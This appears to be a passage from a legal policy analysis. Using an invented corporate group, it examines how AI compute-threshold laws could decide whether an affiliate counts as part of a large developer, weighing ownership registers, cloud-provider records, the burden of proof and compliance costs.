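Finally, suppose the parent sold shares to SpinCo's employees until it held 15 percent. The result of the 50 percent test would not change. The EU's method ignores stakes below 25 percent, so the group's totals would fall back to $490 million and 0.8 × 10^26. In a full vote, the parent would need the votes of 13 of the 30 employees instead of six, but ComputeCo could still cut off SpinCo's credit.

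None of these changes affects that credit, which is the best reason to treat SpinCo as part of the group. Most of the case for dependence would disappear if outside investors held the other 60 percent, chose the board and gave SpinCo the money to pay an unrelated cloud company, even though SpinCo would still be 14 months old, based in the parent's building and staffed largely by former ResearchCo employees.

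### Three ways to combine the tests

We need a pass mark for each indicator before we can compare ways of combining them. For this example, a company passes on ownership if no other group holds 50 percent or more of its votes, on premises if it doesn't rent from a shareholder, on staff if most of its employees came from elsewhere, and on history if it has been in business for three years. SpinCo as first described passes only on ownership.

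The strictest rule would treat a company as independent only if it passed all four tests. The most lenient would require it to pass just one. Under a third rule, officials would presume that a company was dependent if another group held at least 25 percent of its votes or supplied most of its compute, and the company could rebut this by proving that it made its own decisions about the training. (Majority-owned companies would count automatically and could not rebut anything.)

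In this table, SpinCo is really dependent in every version except the last.

| Version of SpinCo | Tests passed | All four required | Any one suffices | Presumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first described | Ownership | Dependent | Independent (wrong) | Dependent |
| Four years old | Ownership, history | Dependent | Independent (wrong) | Dependent |
| Own premises | Ownership, premises | Dependent | Independent (wrong) | Dependent |
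| Outside customers | Ownership | Dependent | Independent (wrong) | Dependent |
| Parent holds 15% | Ownership | Dependent | Independent (wrong) | Dependent, because of the compute |
| Outside investors and an unrelated cloud company | Ownership | Dependent (wrong) | Independent | Independent, if it proves its case |

The lenient rule is even worse than it looks in the table. SalesCo may well have its own building and ten years of business, so it would count as independent even though its parent owns all its shares. The revenue counted for the group would then never exceed SalesCo's $460 million.

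Requiring a company to pass all four tests gives the right answer in five of the six rows, but only because five of these invented companies are dependent. The rule would do much worse among real start-ups, because every laboratory less than three years old would fail it.

A legislator also has to specify what the tests are supposed to prove. If officials needed all four indicators to prove *dependence*, SpinCo could escape by passing one test, as under the lenient rule. The SBA's newly organized concern rule also requires all its conditions to be met for affiliation. It works better because its conditions describe one particular maneuver, while premises, staff, age and ownership can vary independently.

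The presumption can also produce wrong results. SpinCo's chief scientist could sign a training plan that ResearchCo wrote, and an official might accept it as proof of independence. An honest start-up with poor records might fail to prove its independence. Companies would also avoid the presumption by staying just below its figures, with a 24 percent stake and 49 percent of the compute, though a regulator could still try to prove that they were dependent.

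To weigh evidence like SpinCo's, the SBA considered "the totality of the circumstances" and could find affiliation even when no single factor was enough, according to the Code of Federal Regulations. That approach is flexible, but it assigns no weights to its factors, a weakness the Seventh Circuit found in the single-employer test. An AI law could use a narrower test based on who could start, change or stop the training run. If ComputeCo could stop it by refusing credit and the parent's managers had approved the plan, good accounts and a separate payroll would not be enough to show that SpinCo was independent.

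### Who has to prove what

Under the presumption, the regulator would have to prove the 40 percent stake or the source of the compute, and SpinCo would have to prove the rest. This is reasonable mainly because SpinCo and the parent have the documents. Avoiding the heavier duties by being small is also a kind of benefit, and people who claim an exemption often have to show that they qualify.

SpinCo could object that it can't prove a negative, such as never having received instructions from its parent. The law should therefore require positive facts: who approved the training plan, who negotiated the price of compute, and whether SpinCo ever got a quote from another supplier. An official would then decide whether SpinCo was more likely than not to be independent.

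A further difficulty is that SpinCo and the parent both benefit if SpinCo looks independent. In an ordinary contract dispute the two sides check each other's claims, but the parties to the sublease and the cloud contract have little reason to. Records from outsiders are therefore better evidence than records the companies made for each other.

| Fact | Main records | What they leave open | Check from outside the group |
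|---|---|---|---|
| Premises | Sublease, rent payments, entry logs | Who directs the people working there | Bank records, the building's owner |
| Staff | Payroll, contracts, share grants | Whether former managers still give orders | Payroll tax filings |
| Compute | Cloud contract, invoices, usage logs | What the operations were for | Electricity bills, chip purchases |
| Ownership | Share register, shareholder and loan agreements | Informal promises | Official ownership registers |
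| History | Audited accounts, customer contracts | Whether the business began in another company | The customers themselves |

Electricity bills would be a good check on ComputeCo. The whole model took about 98 million chip-hours, 56 million for ResearchCo and 42 million for SpinCo. If each chip used 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, the utility would have supplied about 137 gigawatt-hours. The bills would show roughly how much computing took place, but not how the two companies divided it.

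SpinCo's loan agreement is also much more convincing if both companies signed it before the training than if they wrote it after a regulator asked. National Law Review advises developers covered by New York's RAISE Act to prepare a memorandum recording their affiliates' revenue and their assumptions about compute. A memorandum written in advance would at least stop SpinCo from changing its explanation later.

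### Ownership registers in the US and the EU

An official looking for SpinCo's owners would now find very little in a US government register. Under the Corporate Transparency Act, companies were supposed to report their beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control them, to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced on August 11 that American companies and people would no longer have to report this information. The Treasury will also delete what Americans had already reported. The rule took effect three days later, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz's *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*.

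If SpinCo is a Delaware company, the federal register will therefore have no entry for it. If it is a foreign company registered to do business in the United States, it must still report its foreign owners but not its American ones. Butler Snow's *FinCEN Finalizes Changes to the Corporate Transparency Act* warns that the change is "not necessarily" the end of the act for American companies. The act remains law, so a later administration could try to restore the reporting duty, but it would have to collect the deleted information again.

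The EU is keeping its registers and tightening reporting requirements for companies. Under rules that apply from 2027, a beneficial owner is a natural person who holds at least 25 percent of a company or controls it in some other way. Transparency International EU's *European Union’s regulatory legislative framework on beneficial ownership* (2026) explains that a company must check for ownership and control in parallel, even if it has already found a large shareholder. The company must report changes within 28 days and verify its information every year.

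Suppose SpinCo is a European company and one founder owns 60 percent of the parent. If the parent holds 40 percent of SpinCo, SpinCo must name the founder, because the founder controls a company holding more than 25 percent of it. SalesCo's entry would also name the founder, so an official comparing the two entries would have good reason to check whether the companies are connected. If the parent holds 15 percent, SpinCo would name the founder only if SpinCo itself concluded that the founder controlled it by other means.

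If thousands of people owned the parent and none of them controlled it, the registers might not list anyone for the parent's stake. They list people because they are meant to help trace criminal money to individuals, whereas an AI regulator mostly wants to know which company is the parent.

An AI regulator might not get access to the registers anyway. Tax authorities, police and anti-money-laundering supervisors can consult them directly, but Mondaq's *AMLD6 And Beneficial Ownership Central Registers* mentions no AI regulator in its list of authorities. Banks and other businesses that must check their customers can also consult them. Everyone else needs a legitimate interest in fighting money laundering or related crimes. Transparency International's *Countdown to new EU beneficial ownership rules* explains that journalists and academics are presumed to have one, but only if their work is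 connected to those subjects, so a reporter investigating compute thresholds would struggle to qualify.

Governments have been slow to apply even these rules. They had until July 10, 2026 to open their registers on the new terms, and the European Commission sent formal notices to 18 member states that had not reported doing so in full, according to Știrile ProTV's *Comisia Europeană a cerut României implementarea Directivei privind combaterea spălării banilor*. The data company Kyckr tested the registers in July and August and found that people outside the EU could in practice use only 12 of the 27, though this count deserves some caution because it comes from a vendor.

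Shareholder lists won't fill the gap for the public. On September 3, 2026, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a challenge by seventeen minority shareholders to a Latvian law that put details of every shareholder in public limited companies online. According to Mondaq's *CJEU Clarifies The Limits Of Public Access To Shareholder Information*, the judges did not think fighting money laundering made it necessary to show every shareholder's data to the general public. But the ruling concerns personal data, which does not normally include the name of a corporate shareholder. A legislature could probably still publish the fact that the parent owns 40 percent of SpinCo.

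The most useful documents may already be in an official file. ALTIUS's *Can Anyone Access The UBO Register?* (2026) notes that Belgian companies must upload proof of what they report, such as an extract from the share register or a shareholders' agreement. Outsiders can't see these documents, even with access to the register. An AI law could require SpinCo to send the regulator the same documents.

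### Registration and cloud records

New York's new register covers only large frontier developers, so SpinCo and its parent would not appear in it unless someone had already decided to count them together.

Even then the parent's 40 percent stake might be missing, because the list of owners starts at 5 percent for private companies but at 50 percent for public ones. Under the wording of the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a privately held SpinCo with a publicly traded parent fits both descriptions. The office that runs the register decides what information the filing must contain, so it could avoid the problem by asking every developer that files for all stakes of 5 percent or more.

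The fine for failing to file or to correct false information is $1,000 a day. Over a year that is $365,000, less than 0.1 percent of the group's revenue, so the fine alone wouldn't deter a group like this one.

Registering models would avoid part of the ownership question. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, proposes that developers register their most advanced models with the government before deploying them in the country, disclosing the compute and data used in training, the tests they had run and the risks they knew of. Commercial buyers would face penalties for failing to check that a model was registered, much as employers do for failing to check that a new worker may legally work.

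For the invented group, the entry would show a model trained with 1.4 × 10^26 operations, regardless of who owned SpinCo. SalesCo's customers would have a reason to ask for the registration, so the regulator would not have to find the model by itself. Hadfield's list of disclosures doesn't include the companies that supplied the compute, but they could be added in one more line on the form. That line would not prove who was in charge, but Hadfield wants penalties for fraud, so false answers would at least be punishable.

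Cloud companies' records could confirm how much compute the group used. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that American providers verify the identity of customers who use very large amounts of compute, keep records on them and report the high-risk ones, as banks do. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) explains that providers already know which chips a customer had and for how many hours, because they bill for them. Customers can hardly falsify that information, but names and addresses are easier to fake. For the biggest customers, the paper suggests the deeper checks that banks use, which can include commissioning reports on the people behind a company.

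Those records would still not reveal the group's total if each account were counted separately, because ResearchCo's 0.8 × 10^26 operations and SpinCo's 0.6 × 10^26 are both below the threshold. Heim and colleagues anticipate that developers may train a model in stages through several providers or accounts, and recommend recording the speed of the computing available to a customer as well as the total. A customer who rented enough chips to reach 10^26 operations in three months would then be visible after a few weeks. Providers can also see how much data enters and leaves a cluster, so they might notice a large file transfer if a half-trained model moved from ResearchCo's account to SpinCo's.

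It is harder to establish what the chips were used for. In one study that the paper cites, software identified with 95 percent accuracy which of ten kinds of AI model was running. The researchers mostly ran the test workloads themselves, in more controlled conditions than those in a commercial data center, and an error rate of 5 percent may be too high if every error leads to a report to the government. Providers currently can't see the details of a customer's training without looking at the customer's code or data.

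The larger problem is that ComputeCo, the provider, belongs to the parent and would be keeping records about its own sister company. Egan and Heim left in-house compute for further research, but the later paper argues that an AI company shouldn't escape the checks by calling its use internal. A regulator would need to inspect ComputeCo's logs itself or have an outside auditor do so.

### The cost for small developers

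If lawyers charged SpinCo $250,000 to prepare its evidence, the fee would be about 0.2 percent of its compute bill. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended the end of American ownership reporting as relief for millions of law-abiding business owners, but that argument is weak for SpinCo because the expense would be so small relative to its spending.

But the presumption could reach much smaller firms. Suppose the parent also owns 30 percent of a start-up that earns $12 million a year and fine-tunes ResearchCo's model with 10^22 operations, using about $17,500 of compute. Adding the start-up's revenue to $490 million gives $502 million, so the start-up's status could matter as much as SpinCo's. The same lawyers would cost 14 times as much as the start-up's compute.

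A minimum size would help. The law could exempt a minority-owned company from the presumption if it supplied less than 10^25 operations, worth about $17.5 million, and had less than $25 million in revenue. If the group then divided SpinCo into three companies, each with $17 million in revenue and 2 × 10^25 operations, the presumption would still apply to all three because each would exceed the compute limit. A group could still avoid the presumption by splitting a sales business, so the exemption should end when a group's exempt companies together exceed either limit.

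The regulator could also question the parent first, since the parent has the bigger legal department and knows which companies it has invested in. The start-up would then only have to confirm or correct the parent's answers.

A founder who learns that a 25 percent stake brings a legal presumption may sell an investor only 24 percent or choose another investor. This matters because young laboratories often need a technology company's money and chips. A group wrongly counted as a large developer would also have to help pay for administering New York's act. Large developers pay these costs in "pro rata shares", but the disclosure section doesn't specify the basis for dividing them. If the office spent $4 million a year and eight developers split the cost equally, a group with $540 million in revenue would pay $500,000, the same as a company a hundred times its size.
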